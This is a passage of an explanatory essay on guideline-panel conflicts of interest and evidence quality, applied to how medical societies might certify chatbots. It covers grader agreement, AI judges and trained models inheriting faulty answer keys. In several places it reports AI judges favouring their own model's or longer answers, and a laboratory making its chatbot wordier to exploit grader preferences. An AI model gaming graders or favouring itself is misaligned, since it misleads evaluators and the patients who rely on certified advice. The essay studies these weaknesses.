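Some of the improvement may be only in the writing. AGREE II is meant to guide panels as well as appraisers, so a society can raise its score by adding paragraphs that cover the checklist's items, even if its panel works exactly as before. Those paragraphs still help readers. Mao and colleagues found that 28% of guidelines reviewed by outsiders before publication were of high quality, against fewer than 2% of the rest. That comparison is partly circular, because outside review is one of the items that raise an AGREE II score.

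The worst guidelines have not caught up with the best. Scores for editorial independence in the sepsis guidelines ranged from 6% to 100%. Overall scores in *Quality of osteoporosis management guidelines produced in China*, from October 2026, ranged from 35% to 95%. A laboratory choosing a professional society today faces nearly the full range of quality.

### How thin the evidence can be

A panel can follow every step properly and still have little good evidence to work with. Fanaroff and colleagues studied 26 current guidelines from the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association in a 2019 JAMA paper, and found that the median share of recommendations with high-quality evidence, such as several randomised trials, was 7.9%. The share varied widely between guidelines, from about 1% at the lower quartile to 15% at the upper. These two bodies are among the richest and most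 experienced guideline makers in medicine, and cardiology has an unusual number of large trials.

Weak evidence ought to produce cautious advice, but it often doesn't. In the hepatitis C guidance of the US societies for liver disease and infectious disease, 64.6% of strong recommendations were based on a single randomised trial or on expert opinion, according to a 2022 letter in Hepatology by Murayama and others, cited in *Evaluation of Financial Conflicts of Interest and Quality of Evidence* (Shigeta, Murayama and colleagues, 2023). Grouping these together is rather harsh, because one large, well-run trial can justify a strong recommendation and an expert's opinion rarely can. Still, Lima and colleagues would want a special reason for each strong recommendation that had no trial behind it.

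Shigeta and colleagues did their own count of the 471 recommendations in the American Diabetes Association's 2021 standards of care. They found that 138 (29%) had high-quality evidence, 61 (13%) had low-quality evidence and 97 (21%) were based on expert opinion. Of those based on expert opinion, 94 (97%) encouraged doctors to do something, compared with 126 (91%) of those with high-quality evidence. Panels may be more willing to recommend action when nobody has tested it, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

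Only one of the association's 25 authors had failed to declare a payment under its own one-year rule. So a society can be honest about money and still have to base a third of its advice on weak evidence or opinion. Most criteria in a chatbot rubric would also rest on weak evidence or opinion. A psychiatric panel might have good trials showing that stopping sertraline abruptly causes symptoms, but only its members' experience to guide how many weeks the reduction should take. If both criteria are worth 8 points, the chatbot's score won't reflect the difference in evidence.

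### One trial, two blood pressure targets

Guidelines on high blood pressure have long differed in quality. *A Systematic Review of Recent Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2013) scored 11 of them and found that their scores for rigour ranged from 8% to 86%. Careful panels can also disagree. In November 2017 cardiologists lowered the threshold for hypertension in a new guideline. The American Academy of Family Physicians refused to endorse it the next month and continued to endorse a 2014 guideline with higher thresholds.

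Much of the argument was about a trial called SPRINT, which enrolled 9,361 people at high risk of heart disease and stroke. Doctors aimed for a systolic pressure (the upper number) below 120 in half of them and below 140 in the other half. After a little over three years, 3.3% of the lower-target group had died, compared with 4.5% of the higher-target group. The lower-target group also had more fainting, dangerously low blood pressure and kidney injury.

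The family physicians objected that most of the cardiologists' guideline did not come from a systematic review, that it gave SPRINT too much weight compared with other trials, and that it paid too little attention to harm. They also pointed out that the chairman of the guideline panel had led SPRINT's steering committee, which is an intellectual conflict of interest. Earlier that year, they and the American College of Physicians had issued a guideline for people aged 60 and over, after a systematic review that included SPRINT. It set a target below 150 for most patients and suggested considering 140 for some at high risk, while the cardiologists' guideline set a target below 130 for most people over 65.

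A healthy 70-year-old with a systolic pressure of 145 therefore needed drugs under one guideline but not the other. The two sides mostly agreed about what had happened in the trial, but disagreed about how far its results applied to people at lower risk and how many fainting spells are worth accepting to prevent one death. Better methods would narrow a disagreement like this but couldn't settle it, because part of it is about values. If a chatbot told this patient that he didn't need treatment, the family physicians could reasonably pass the answer and the cardiologists could reasonably fail it.

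### Choosing a lenient validator

A laboratory that is free to choose its validator can take advantage of this variation. Philip Mackowiak, one of Kung's co-authors, told American Medical News that "anybody who wants to can basically produce guidelines", and the same is true of verdicts on chatbots. For the sertraline chatbot, a laboratory could approach psychiatrists, family doctors or pharmacists in any of several countries.

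Suppose laboratories have built 100 medical chatbots, of which 50 are acceptable. Five societies offer to validate them, and each would pass 90% of the acceptable chatbots and 20% of the unacceptable ones. If a regulator assigns one society to each chatbot, 45 acceptable chatbots and 10 unacceptable ones will pass. About 82% of the certified chatbots will be acceptable, so the certificate is useful.

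Now suppose a laboratory whose chatbot fails can go to another society, and publishes only the pass. If the societies make their mistakes independently, the chance that an unacceptable chatbot fails all five times is 0.8^5, or 33%, so 67% of these chatbots eventually get a certificate.

| Societies a laboratory can try | Acceptable chatbots certified | Unacceptable chatbots certified | Share of certified chatbots that are acceptable |
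|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 82% |
| 2 | 49 or 50 of 50 | 18 of 50 | 73% |
| 3 | 50 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 67% |
| 5 | 50 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 60% |

Someone who picked a chatbot at random would get an acceptable one 50% of the time. If a chatbot can be submitted to five societies, choosing a certified one raises that chance only to 60%, even though each society is as honest and accurate as before. The certificate looks the same whether it came from the first attempt or the fifth, so a user cannot detect the problem from it.

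Real societies' mistakes would overlap, because psychiatrists who trained on the same textbooks tend to miss the same things. A second or third attempt would therefore help a bad chatbot less than the table suggests. But a laboratory could read the societies' published rubrics and past verdicts and go straight to the most lenient, rather than trying them at random. If one of the five passed everything and every laboratory knew it, all 100 chatbots could be certified, and users would learn nothing from the certificate. The lenient society might be sincere, as the family physicians were about blood pressure. It would also collect all the fees, which would give the other four a reason to lower their standards.

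## Why is an AI model harder to judge than a treatment?

Sertraline is the same drug in a trial, when a guideline panel votes on it, and when a patient takes it five years later, but a chatbot that answers questions about sertraline may have changed between each of those points. The chatbot may also contain more information about the drug than some of the people judging it know. So even a careful psychiatric society with no conflicts of interest could not apply its guideline methods to the chatbot without adapting them.

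### Open-ended questions and answers that vary

A guideline panel starts by narrowing its question, but the chatbot's users ask about many different situations. One asks whether to stop taking a medicine before trying for a baby, another has already stopped and feels dizzy, and a third is asking about his mother's tablets. The society can test only a sample of possible questions, so the quality of its verdict depends on how closely that sample resembles what people really ask.

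Software can produce a much larger sample than a panel could write by hand. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) started with 436 entries from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians. The team, almost all of them at Google, used Gemini models to convert the recommendations into criteria and branching decision trees, and then to write 4,561 patient scenarios for different branches. These scenarios are orderly case descriptions with realistic vital signs and test results, but a worried patient may leave out the most important fact.

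A chatbot can also answer the same question differently each time, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) had five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro calculate 1,047 medical risk scores from patient notes. For 160 of the scores (15%), the copies didn't agree closely enough to settle on an answer, even though risk scores should vary much less than advice.

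A society would therefore need to ask each question several times and decide beforehand whether one dangerous answer in five means failure. Testers can sometimes turn off the randomness, as Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) did for three general-purpose models in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. This makes a test easier to repeat, but ordinary users may not get the same settings.

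### Updates that outpace the panel

Panels often take years to revise a guideline, while AI developers often update a model within months. Suppose a society needs nine months to recruit a panel, write a rubric, grade a chatbot's answers and publish the results, and the developer updates the chatbot every two months. The chatbot will have changed four times by publication. Most of these updates may not affect its advice about antidepressants, but the society cannot know that without testing again.

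Outsiders sometimes cannot tell which version of a model an evaluation covers. Feng and colleagues could find no version number for OpenEvidence, a search engine for clinicians, so they tested it as it stood on 15 June 2026. They also note that the cost of collecting new expert ratings after each update makes such tests hard to keep current.

The right answers also change. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of sacituzumab govitecan, a cancer drug. The European Association of Urology's 2024 guideline recommended considering it. The 2025 guideline dropped it, after its US approval for urothelial cancer (cancer of the urinary tract lining) was withdrawn. A rubric based on the 2024 text would then have rewarded outdated advice and penalised a model that followed the 2025 guideline.

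Giving a model the new guideline only partly solves this problem. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models old recommendations together with evidence from the updated guidelines, covering 1,709 revisions. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases but applied it fully in only 77.9%. When two clinicians reviewed a sample of 300 answers, they judged 61 of the 144 incomplete ones (42%) clinically incorrect. These errors are frequent enough that a society would need to retest a chatbot when the guidance changes, as well as when the model does.

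### Access and outcomes

Once a drug is on the market, researchers can usually buy it and study it without the maker's help. An AI developer can refuse outsiders access to its model or change the model midway through a test, and it usually holds the only record of what users ask. OpenEvidence supplied questions from its own platform and ran the survey of physicians for the study by Feng and colleagues, although they had no affiliation with the company and fixed their analysis in advance. A society that needs this kind of cooperation every few months has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, even if it takes no money.

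For a treatment, a panel would look for trials that show what happened to patients. Few such trials exist for AI models, and good test results are a poor substitute. Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, describe software for detecting polyps during a colonoscopy. It had improved detection in earlier tests, but in a randomised trial in community practice it did not help doctors find more of the growths that matter and made the procedure longer.

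Bergamaschi and colleagues cite a similar result from a randomised trial of an AI assistant in primary care. The assistant improved doctors' treatment plans but did not significantly reduce treatment failures within 14 days. It may still have helped some patients, since a trial can miss a modest effect. But a panel that graded only the treatment plans would have had no reason to doubt that the assistant helped patients.

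Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, quotes Adam Rodman, a physician who studies medical AI, as saying that nobody expects that reference material will necessarily affect patient outcomes. That is reasonable when a doctor looks up a dose and then uses her own judgement, but less so when a patient stops taking sertraline on a chatbot's advice alone.

### Models that may know more than the panel

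In a drug trial, whether patients survive does not depend on what the investigators believe. When a panel grades a chatbot, the score is the panel's opinion, so the chatbot loses marks for a correct answer that the panel wrongly thinks is false.

This problem grows as models improve. Bergamaschi and colleagues asked nine primary care physicians to write management plans for 200 scenarios. The physicians fully followed the BMJ recommendations in 50.5% of plans when working alone and in 70.0% after seeing an AI's recommendations, mostly because they left out fewer steps. A Gemini model graded the plans, and physicians often have good reasons to depart from standard advice, so the 50.5% figure does not mean that half the plans were bad. Still, a grader who would have forgotten a step may not notice that a chatbot's answer omits it.

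A faulty answer key can make good models look worse than they are. Ye and colleagues audited MedCalc-Bench, a widely used test of medical calculation whose answers came partly from an older model, GPT-4. They found that at least 27% of the answers were probably wrong or could not be calculated from the patient notes. Marking recent models against the original answers understated their accuracy by 16 to 23 percentage points. No professional panel wrote those answers, but a panel's rubric could also understate models' accuracy on questions they now answer better than the panel does.

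### Cohen's kappa and the meaning of a pass rate

Without patient outcomes to settle the matter, the main check on graders is whether they agree with one another. Suppose two psychiatrists mark the same 100 answers from the sertraline chatbot:

| | Second psychiatrist passes | Second psychiatrist fails |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist passes | 70 | 10 |
| First psychiatrist fails | 10 | 10 |

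They agree on 80 answers, which sounds good. But each of them passes 80% of the answers, and at that rate guessing alone would produce 68% agreement (0.8 × 0.8 for passes plus 0.2 × 0.2 for fails). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, so these psychiatrists are only 38% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

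Two psychiatrists could each pass 80% of an AI model's answers, with each passing half of the answers that the other fails. If the professional society rejects every answer that either of them fails, the model's pass rate is 70%. If it rejects only the answers that both fail, the pass rate is 90%. With a pass mark of 75%, the model would fail under the first rule and pass under the second.

The 80% also reveals little about how many answers are really acceptable. Suppose every answer has a correct verdict and the psychiatrists make their mistakes independently. The marks above would then fit any of these situations:

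| The psychiatrists' mistakes | Answers that are really acceptable |
|---|---|
| Each misses half the bad answers but never fails a good one | 60% |
| Each misjudges 11% of answers, good and bad alike | 89% |
| Each catches every bad answer but fails one good answer in eight | 91% |

A chatbot that gives bad advice 40% of the time would therefore get the same marks as one that does so 9% of the time. To tell them apart, the society would need a better way to establish the right verdict on at least a few of the answers.

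Agreement this weak is realistic. The physicians in Feng and colleagues' study compared pairs of answers on a five-point scale and came within one point of each other 74% to 77% of the time. Their weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily, was between 0.23 and 0.38 for accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources and completeness, and 0.09 for how easy an answer was to verify. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers to people in distress had similar raw agreement, so their kappa may have been low too.

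Kappa can be low even when grading is careful, because it falls when nearly every answer gets the same mark. Zeng and colleagues had two AI judges grade the same answers. The judges agreed 94.5% of the time on whether an answer recognised a change in guidance, but their kappa was only 0.57, because nearly all the answers recognised it. They agreed less often (88.5%) on whether an answer applied the change fully, yet kappa was higher, at 0.76. If a society publishes the full table of marks, readers can see whether a low kappa reflects frequent disagreement or nearly uniform marks.

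Graders also sometimes disagree because their values differ, as the cardiologists and family physicians did over blood pressure. More training in the rubric would remove this disagreement only if the rubric specified whose priorities to adopt.

### Training an AI judge to grade like the panel

Unlike a panel, an AI judge can regrade thousands of answers after every model update, but it is difficult to make the judge grade as the panel would.

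Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, collected 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given to answers from 160 clinicians and nine AI models. Three leading models given the same rubrics often disagreed with the physicians and with one another. The researchers then trained a smaller open model, Qwen3-32B, on the physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task and called it PrecepTron. The table shows how often each judge's scores on other cases were close to the physicians' scores, meaning within one point on a scale of 0 to 5 or within 10% of full marks.

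| Task | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-32B, untrained | PrecepTron | Physicians with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing published hospital cases | 87% | 74% | 83% | 82% | 92% | 92% |
| Diagnostic reasoning | 30% | 28% | 68% | 46% | 61% | 67% |
| Decisions about management | 71% | 84% | 80% | 72% | 80% | 95% |
| Consultation notes | 75% | 82% | 78% | 76% | 81% | 77% |
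| Emergency department diagnosis | 87% | 91% | 86% | 87% | 91% | 88% |

Training helped on all five tasks, although PrecepTron still fell well short of the physicians on management decisions, which are probably the closest to advice on stopping sertraline. Putting scored examples in the prompt instead of training on them did not reliably help, and on consultation notes it reduced agreement from 76% to 67%. PrecepTron also reproduced the main findings of five published studies without new human grading. A society could use this method to repeat its panel's test on each new version of a chatbot. Buckley and colleagues think 50 to 100 scored answers would be enough to start.

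Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that the judge learns the panel's preferences along with its skill. If the psychiatrists who train the judge reward unnecessary referrals, the judge will reward such referrals too, in every later version of the chatbot.

A fast judge can at least help expose a weak rubric. Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 at most about the first 40 words of difficult published cases. It included the right diagnosis in a list of ten in 42% of them, which would count as a success in many studies. It placed the right diagnosis in the top three in only 14%. Some of the high scores in earlier studies may therefore reflect good guesses from very little information.

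*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* describes a method that starts from experts' reasons instead of their scores. Researchers interview senior experts about specific AI answers and turn their reasoning into written standards. Other experts use the standards to label a set of answers, and engineers then adjust an AI judge until it reproduces those labels. The standards stay fixed during this last step, so nobody can rewrite them to suit the judge.

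The team has tested this method on news reporting, not medicine. Two experts used the standards to classify the sources that AI models cited, and their agreement was 0.83 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. Their agreement on whether an answer was politically neutral was 0.72. The judge's F1 scores on these two tasks were 0.81 and 0.86. An F1 score of 1 means a judge makes no false alarms and misses nothing.

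In a separate comparison, the expert-guided judge had a kappa of 0.79 with the experts on which sources were unsuitable, while two AI coding agents that wrote their own rubrics had kappas of 0.03 and 0.30. But the agents had no expert labels to learn from and only one round of revision, and the team sells this kind of expertise. The judge's ratings of the sourcing of whole answers correlated only weakly with the experts' (0.37).

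Written standards have an advantage for a professional body because outsiders can read and object to them, whereas preferences learned from scores are hidden inside the model. But scores record what experts do, which may differ from what they say in an interview, so a professional body could reasonably use both.

### Biases in AI judges

AI judges may favour longer answers or answers from their own model family. Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 repeat the physicians' comparisons. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, which the physicians had ranked last. Even when combined, the three judges' rankings had about zero correlation with the physicians'. Yet Buckley and colleagues found no systematic favouritism in GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6. Their judges followed scoring rubrics, which may leave less room for favouritism than simply asking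 which answer is better.

Human graders may share the preference for length. In Feng and colleagues' study, physicians tended to rate whichever system gave the longer answer as more accurate. The longer answers may really have been better, but a laboratory could exploit this preference by making its chatbot wordier.

Researchers seldom check for these biases. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, reviewed 49 studies that used AI judges in healthcare. Thirteen used no human experts to validate the judge, and the other 36 used a median of three. Only 13 of the 49 studies tested for any bias, one tested for a preference for longer answers, and none checked whether the judge's scores stayed stable over time.

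Li and colleagues also warn that a judge and a chatbot from the same model family may have the same gaps in knowledge. If both lack the information that a drug interaction is dangerous, the judge will pass an answer that ignores it. Comparing the judge with three physicians would reveal the gap only if the test included that interaction and at least one of the physicians knew about it.

### How a guideline's errors can reach the model

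An accurate AI judge does not help if the standard it applies is wrong. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench has no formal link between its criteria and the medical evidence, and proposes generating rubrics automatically from authoritative guidelines. Anyone could then trace a criterion to its source, but the rubric would also copy the source's faults. Suppose a panel with industry ties recommends a new antidepressant too early. The AI judge would follow the rubric and award points for mentioning the drug, and the laboratory would train its model to earn them. Doctors who read the guideline could set the recommendation aside, but training would push the model towards following it in every conversation where it seemed to apply.

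Ye and colleagues tested the last step in that chain, whether a faulty answer key produces a faulty model. They trained two identical copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding one for matching MedCalc-Bench's original answers and the other for matching corrected ones. They tested both on 50 disputed cases that physicians had worked out for themselves. Both copies started at 28%. Late in training, the copy trained on the original answers averaged 38.4%, and the copy trained on the corrected answers averaged 51.9%.

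The 13.5-point gap overstates the typical effect, because the researchers chose cases where the two sets of answers differed sharply. On a broader test of 887 questions, marked mostly against the corrected answers, the gap was 8.7 points. The errors also came from an AI model and faulty code, not from a guideline. Nobody appears to have run the same experiment with guidelines from panels with and without conflicts of interest. A conflicted panel's bias would probably pass into a model in the same way, since training rewards answers that match the answer key.

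Even a guideline with no errors can lead a model to give poor advice. *Cultural bias in large language models’ ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* notes that medical societies in different countries issue conflicting guidelines, especially on imaging the brain and spine. Bergamaschi and colleagues built 731 scenarios around differences between BMJ's US and international advice. A model trained on one country's rubric could give patients elsewhere advice that their doctors would consider wrong.

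Writing the rubric can introduce further errors. Suppose one criterion gives 6 points for mentioning at least one of dizziness, nausea and irritability as a withdrawal symptom. An answer that mentions only dizziness gets all 6 points, but if the society splits the criterion into three worth 2 points each, the same answer gets 2. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, made this kind of change to the physician-written rubrics of HealthBench Professional, a test based on clinicians' conversations with AI. Scores in the affected conversations moved by up to 15.9 percentage points, though the ranking of the six models they compared stayed the same. A hospital choosing between chatbots could therefore ignore the problem, but a society that uses a fixed pass mark could reach a different verdict depending on how it wrote the criteria.

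### Two blinded tests with opposite results

In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a comparison by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York medical centre. They tested three general-purpose models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) against two specialised tools for clinicians (OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI). The study is a useful example of testing by people who built none of the products.

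According to Spichak, the team first used 500 questions from HealthBench and MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, and had a panel of three AI models assess the answers. The journal's reviewers objected that the general-purpose models might have seen the answers in training, so the team added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Three physicians from a group of 12 graded each reply for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, without knowing which product it came from.

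The general-purpose models did better than the specialised tools on all three sets of questions. According to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, Gemini scored 97.4% on the licensing questions, against 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. On HealthBench, GPT scored 88.0% and both specialised tools scored just over 60%. Two outside experts told Spichak that the physicians' queries were the most convincing part. One of them, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, added that this kind of grading favours general-purpose models because they write more fluently.

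OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. It said the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest because they had asked for access to its technology for their own competing product and it had refused. Oermann said they had disclosed relevant interests as the journal and their institution required. UpToDate complained that outsiders could not reproduce the sample. The team had published only some of the 100 questions.

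Feng and colleagues' study, which was also blinded, reached the opposite conclusion. They had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 25 percentage points higher than its loss rate, while none of the three general-purpose models won more often than it lost. But OpenEvidence had recruited the 149 physicians by emailing 12,000, and about half of the 149 had accounts with it. OpenEvidence also led among physicians without accounts, though by a smaller margin.

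Neither test was neutral, even though the products' names were hidden. According to Feng and colleagues, Oermann's team took its real queries from a version of ChatGPT for organisations. Feng and colleagues took their own from OpenEvidence. Each test therefore used questions from people who had chosen one of the competing products, and that product, or one like it, came out ahead.

The source of the questions can't fully explain the disagreement, because the two teams also got different results on HealthBench questions, which both used. On those questions, OpenEvidence was far behind when AI models graded the answers for Oermann's team, but 14 points ahead on accuracy when physicians compared answers side by side for Feng and colleagues. The teams tested different versions of the models, which may explain some of the difference. The rest probably comes from who graded the answers and how,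 so a professional society's choice of grading method could determine which chatbots pass.

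## Which safeguards have guideline makers tried, and do they work?

Guideline makers have tried to control bias mainly through rules about who may join a panel, speak and vote. Hardly anyone has tested whether these rules improve recommendations. The strongest evidence for any safeguard comes from a trial of pollution auditors in India.

### Rules for the panel

The Institute of Medicine (2011), which advises the US government and public on health, wrote the best-known set of rules.

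| Rule | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| Candidates declare their interests in writing before selection | A society discovering a conflict only once it is awkward to remove the person |
| Each panellist explains to the others how their conflicts could affect the guideline | Colleagues not knowing which arguments to treat with caution |
| Panellists sell investments in affected companies and leave their advisory boards and marketing work | Panellists gaining or losing money through a recommendation |
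| The chair and co-chair have no conflicts | A conflicted person steering the agenda and the discussion |
| Panellists with conflicts are a minority | A bloc that can outvote everyone else |
| Funders have no role in developing the guideline | A sponsor choosing the questions or editing the answers |

The minority rule is weaker than it sounds. A panel of 15 can still include seven people with ties to a laboratory. Judging by the FDA votes, this could raise the chance of passing for that laboratory's borderline chatbot from 50% to about 64%. The seven can also try to persuade the other eight. Most of the organisations that Campsall and colleagues found with such a rule had broken it.

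The institute also wants clinicians to declare services that provide much of their income. It accepts that some panels can't work without specialists who earn their living this way, but it counts them as conflicted and would keep them in the minority. If a psychiatric society's 15-member panel were deciding how much psychiatric care people need, this rule, applied strictly, would limit psychiatrists to seven seats.

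In 2015 the Guidelines International Network published nine principles for managing conflicts of interest. Amir Qaseem, a former chair of the network, described the handling of conflicts as "often unsatisfactory" in ACP's *Guidelines International Network issues principles for managing conflicts of interest*. Under the first principle, developers should make every possible effort to avoid members with direct financial conflicts or relevant indirect ones, such as a stake in their own research. The network concedes that some panels cannot avoid such members, according to the limbic's *9 principles for managing conflicts of interest*.

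The network is stricter than the institute about voting. It says experts with conflicts may contribute to discussions of particular topics, but nobody with a direct financial conflict should help decide the direction or strength of a recommendation. A psychiatrist who consults for the maker of an antidepressant could answer the panel's questions and then leave before the decision. The network also wants an oversight committee to apply the rules, and wants members to update their declarations at every meeting. The updates matter because, as The Rheumatologist notes, guidelines can take more than two years and it is easy to lose track of conflicts in that time.

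### Three levels of conflict

The American College of Physicians (ACP), the US society for internists, grades conflicts of interest by severity. According to MDedge, members of the ACP's guidelines committee report health-related interests from the past three years and update their forms before each in-person meeting, and a separate panel reviews the disclosures.

| Level | Typical case | Discussion | Authorship | Vote |
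|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | A current tie to a company with a direct financial stake in the conclusions | No | No | No |
| Moderate | The member's own recent research on the question | Yes | No | No |
| Low | A past or less relevant tie | Yes | Yes | Yes |

ACP's *Conflicts of Interest Management* (2026) lists the conflict ratings for its committee's April meeting. One member became a site co-investigator in September 2025 on a study funded by Grail, which sells a blood test for many kinds of cancer, and disclosed the role to ACP on 26 March 2026. ACP rated the conflict high and recused him from discussion, authorship and voting on obesity, menopause, and methods for "living" guidelines, which panels update continually. The role ended on 15 April, and from the next day ACP rated the conflict low, which allows full participation.

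The system worked as designed, but the case shows two weaknesses. The role was disclosed six and a half months after it began, and ACP could not manage the conflict until then. The rating also fell from high to low overnight when the study ended, although someone who hopes to work with the company again is still not neutral. A waiting period would deal with this, but it would exclude some experts for longer. ACP does not explain why a cancer-test company would have a stake in advice on menopause, so outsiders can't judge whether the original rating was right.

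ACP takes intellectual conflicts seriously. Four of the committee's 14 members were rated as having moderate conflicts, all because of their own publications, and three of them had written or were writing systematic reviews. They could explain the evidence but not vote on it. ACP also gave a member of its public panel a moderate rating for an interest that no payment register would have revealed. Someone in his household often speaks and writes about mental health and the overuse of SSRIs (antidepressants such as sertraline).

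In the heart and lung guidelines that Brems and colleagues studied, nobody had reported a recusal over an intellectual conflict. ACP can recuse members for such conflicts because its committee consists mostly of generalists who cover many subjects, so it loses only a member or two on each topic. A panel of antidepressant researchers would lose most of its votes on antidepressants.

### Putting methodologists in charge

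The American College of Chest Physicians tried a more ambitious policy in the ninth edition of its guideline on antithrombotic drugs, which prevent and treat blood clots. Neumann's doctoral thesis, *Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2014), includes two studies of the results. Several of Neumann's co-authors had helped devise the policy.

The college first rejected 13 of 150 nominees for excessive financial conflicts. It then put a methodologist without conflicts in charge of each of the 14 chapters that made recommendations, with a leading specialist as deputy. Specialists with conflicts could help gather and interpret the evidence, but they were not supposed to join the final discussion of, or vote on, any recommendation that their conflict affected.

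The policy gave intellectual conflicts the same weight as financial ones, so it restricted many more people. In *Considering intellectual, in addition to financial, conflicts of interest proved important*, Akl, El-Hachem and colleagues examined declarations from 102 panellists. On at least one recommendation, 37 of them (36%) had an intellectual conflict serious enough to bar them from voting but no financial conflict of that kind. However, such cases arose on only 63 of 431 recommendations (15%). A panel therefore loses much less expertise by recusing people from individual recommendations than by excluding them from the whole guideline.

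In practice, the chapters applied the restrictions loosely, according to six of the eight methodologists and six of the seven leading specialists interviewed. One methodologist described letting everyone comment until they were more or less happy. Most chapters settled their recommendations without a formal vote, so the voting ban seldom applied.

The clearest test came at the final conference, where panellists voted on nine disputes by secret electronic ballot. The organisers repeatedly told them not to vote if they had a conflict of interest. Neumann and colleagues later surveyed all 67 attendees and searched their publications for conflicts. Across seven of the disputes, conflicted panellists recused themselves on 8 of 102 occasions.

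On an eighth dispute, about specialised clinics for patients taking anticoagulants, all 14 conflicted panellists abstained. During that discussion, one attendee had called out to the speaker, "You are conflicted". Public embarrassment may have led panellists to abstain when instructions had not. But published papers rarely mention this kind of interest, and the researchers knew about these 14 panellists only because they had declared it themselves, so the researchers may have missed other conflicted panellists who voted. They found no conflicts on the ninth dispute.

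Some of the people who voted despite a conflict may not have realised they had one. Their declarations to the college covered only their own chapters, while the conference voted on disputes from several chapters. The search of publications may also have picked up ties that had ended too long ago to count.

Neumann and colleagues calculated that the improper votes could have changed at most two results, and one of these seems unlikely to have changed. In that vote, the conference preferred older anticoagulants such as warfarin to low-molecular-weight heparins by ten votes, with 15 panellists with conflicts of interest voting. Nine of the 15 had ties only to makers of the heparins. If those nine voted for their sponsors' products, removing their votes would have widened the margin.

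The share of the guideline's recommendations rated strong fell from 64% in the previous edition to 33%. Some participants gave the new policy part of the credit, and one methodologist said it had led to fewer strong recommendations based on weak evidence. But the college also applied GRADE more strictly in this edition. Agoritsas, Neumann and colleagues (2017), in *Guideline conflict of interest management and methodology heavily impacts on the strength*, attribute the drop to both changes. A comparison of two editions cannot show how much each contributed.

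Participants disagreed most about intellectual conflicts. All the methodologists considered them a possible source of bias, but only five of the ten leading specialists did, and one called the idea "just crap". Some specialists objected that methodologists had intellectual conflicts too, because they had built careers on GRADE and systematic reviews. The three researchers on the interview study who were invested in GRADE acknowledged this fair point. Lima and colleagues, who include one of the policy's designers, also concede that the evidence of harm from intellectual conflicts is limited and comes largely from one review of mammography guidelines.

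Six of the ten specialists came to view the policy more favourably. In two chapters, the methodologist and the specialist quarrelled, and those involved said they were unwilling to work on the next edition. Even the specialists who disliked the policy valued having a methodologist without conflicts of interest on the chapter, and Neumann and colleagues suspect that this did more good than the restrictions on voting. The college still aims for panels without financial or intellectual conflicts, according to CHEST (2023).

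A society that copies this policy will have to choose between keeping votes secret and enforcing recusals. Secret ballots let junior panellists disagree with powerful colleagues, but they also hide who has voted despite being recused. Neumann and colleagues were developing software that would stop anyone with a declared conflict from voting, but it would not stop people who hadn't declared theirs.

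### What the manuals leave out

Most guideline makers have much less detailed rules than ACP or the chest physicians. For *A cross-sectional review of policies on conflicts of interest and funding*, Xun, Guo and colleagues (2025) collected 57 manuals from organisations around the world, three-quarters of them societies or associations, and analysed the conflict-of-interest policies in 54.

| What the policy covers | Policies |
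|---|---|
| Disclosing interests | 54 (100%) |
| Managing conflicts | 35 (65%) |
| Assessing whether a disclosed interest is a conflict | 34 (63%) |
| Publishing conflicts | 28 (52%) |
| Defining a conflict of interest | 19 (35%) |

Every organisation collects declarations of interest, but more than a third have no written procedure for deciding which declared interests matter. Where a conflict of interest isn't defined, panellists must guess what to declare, which may explain some of the undisclosed payments that researchers keep finding. Only six manuals required organisations to report in the guideline how they had assessed and managed panellists' conflicts.

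Rules about funding were even less complete. Of the 28 manuals that mentioned funding, eight required guidelines to name their funders and five limited the funders' role, although the Institute of Medicine had said that funders should have none. Xun and colleagues stopped searching in September 2021 and read only manuals in English, so some organisations may have better policies now. They also did not check whether anyone followed the manuals.

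### Publicly funded guideline makers

Governments can avoid some of these problems by paying for guidelines themselves. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes them for England's health service. In the United States, a federal agency supports the Preventive Services Task Force, whose members are volunteers. Neither NICE nor the Task Force has to please dues-paying members or sell exhibition space to drug companies.

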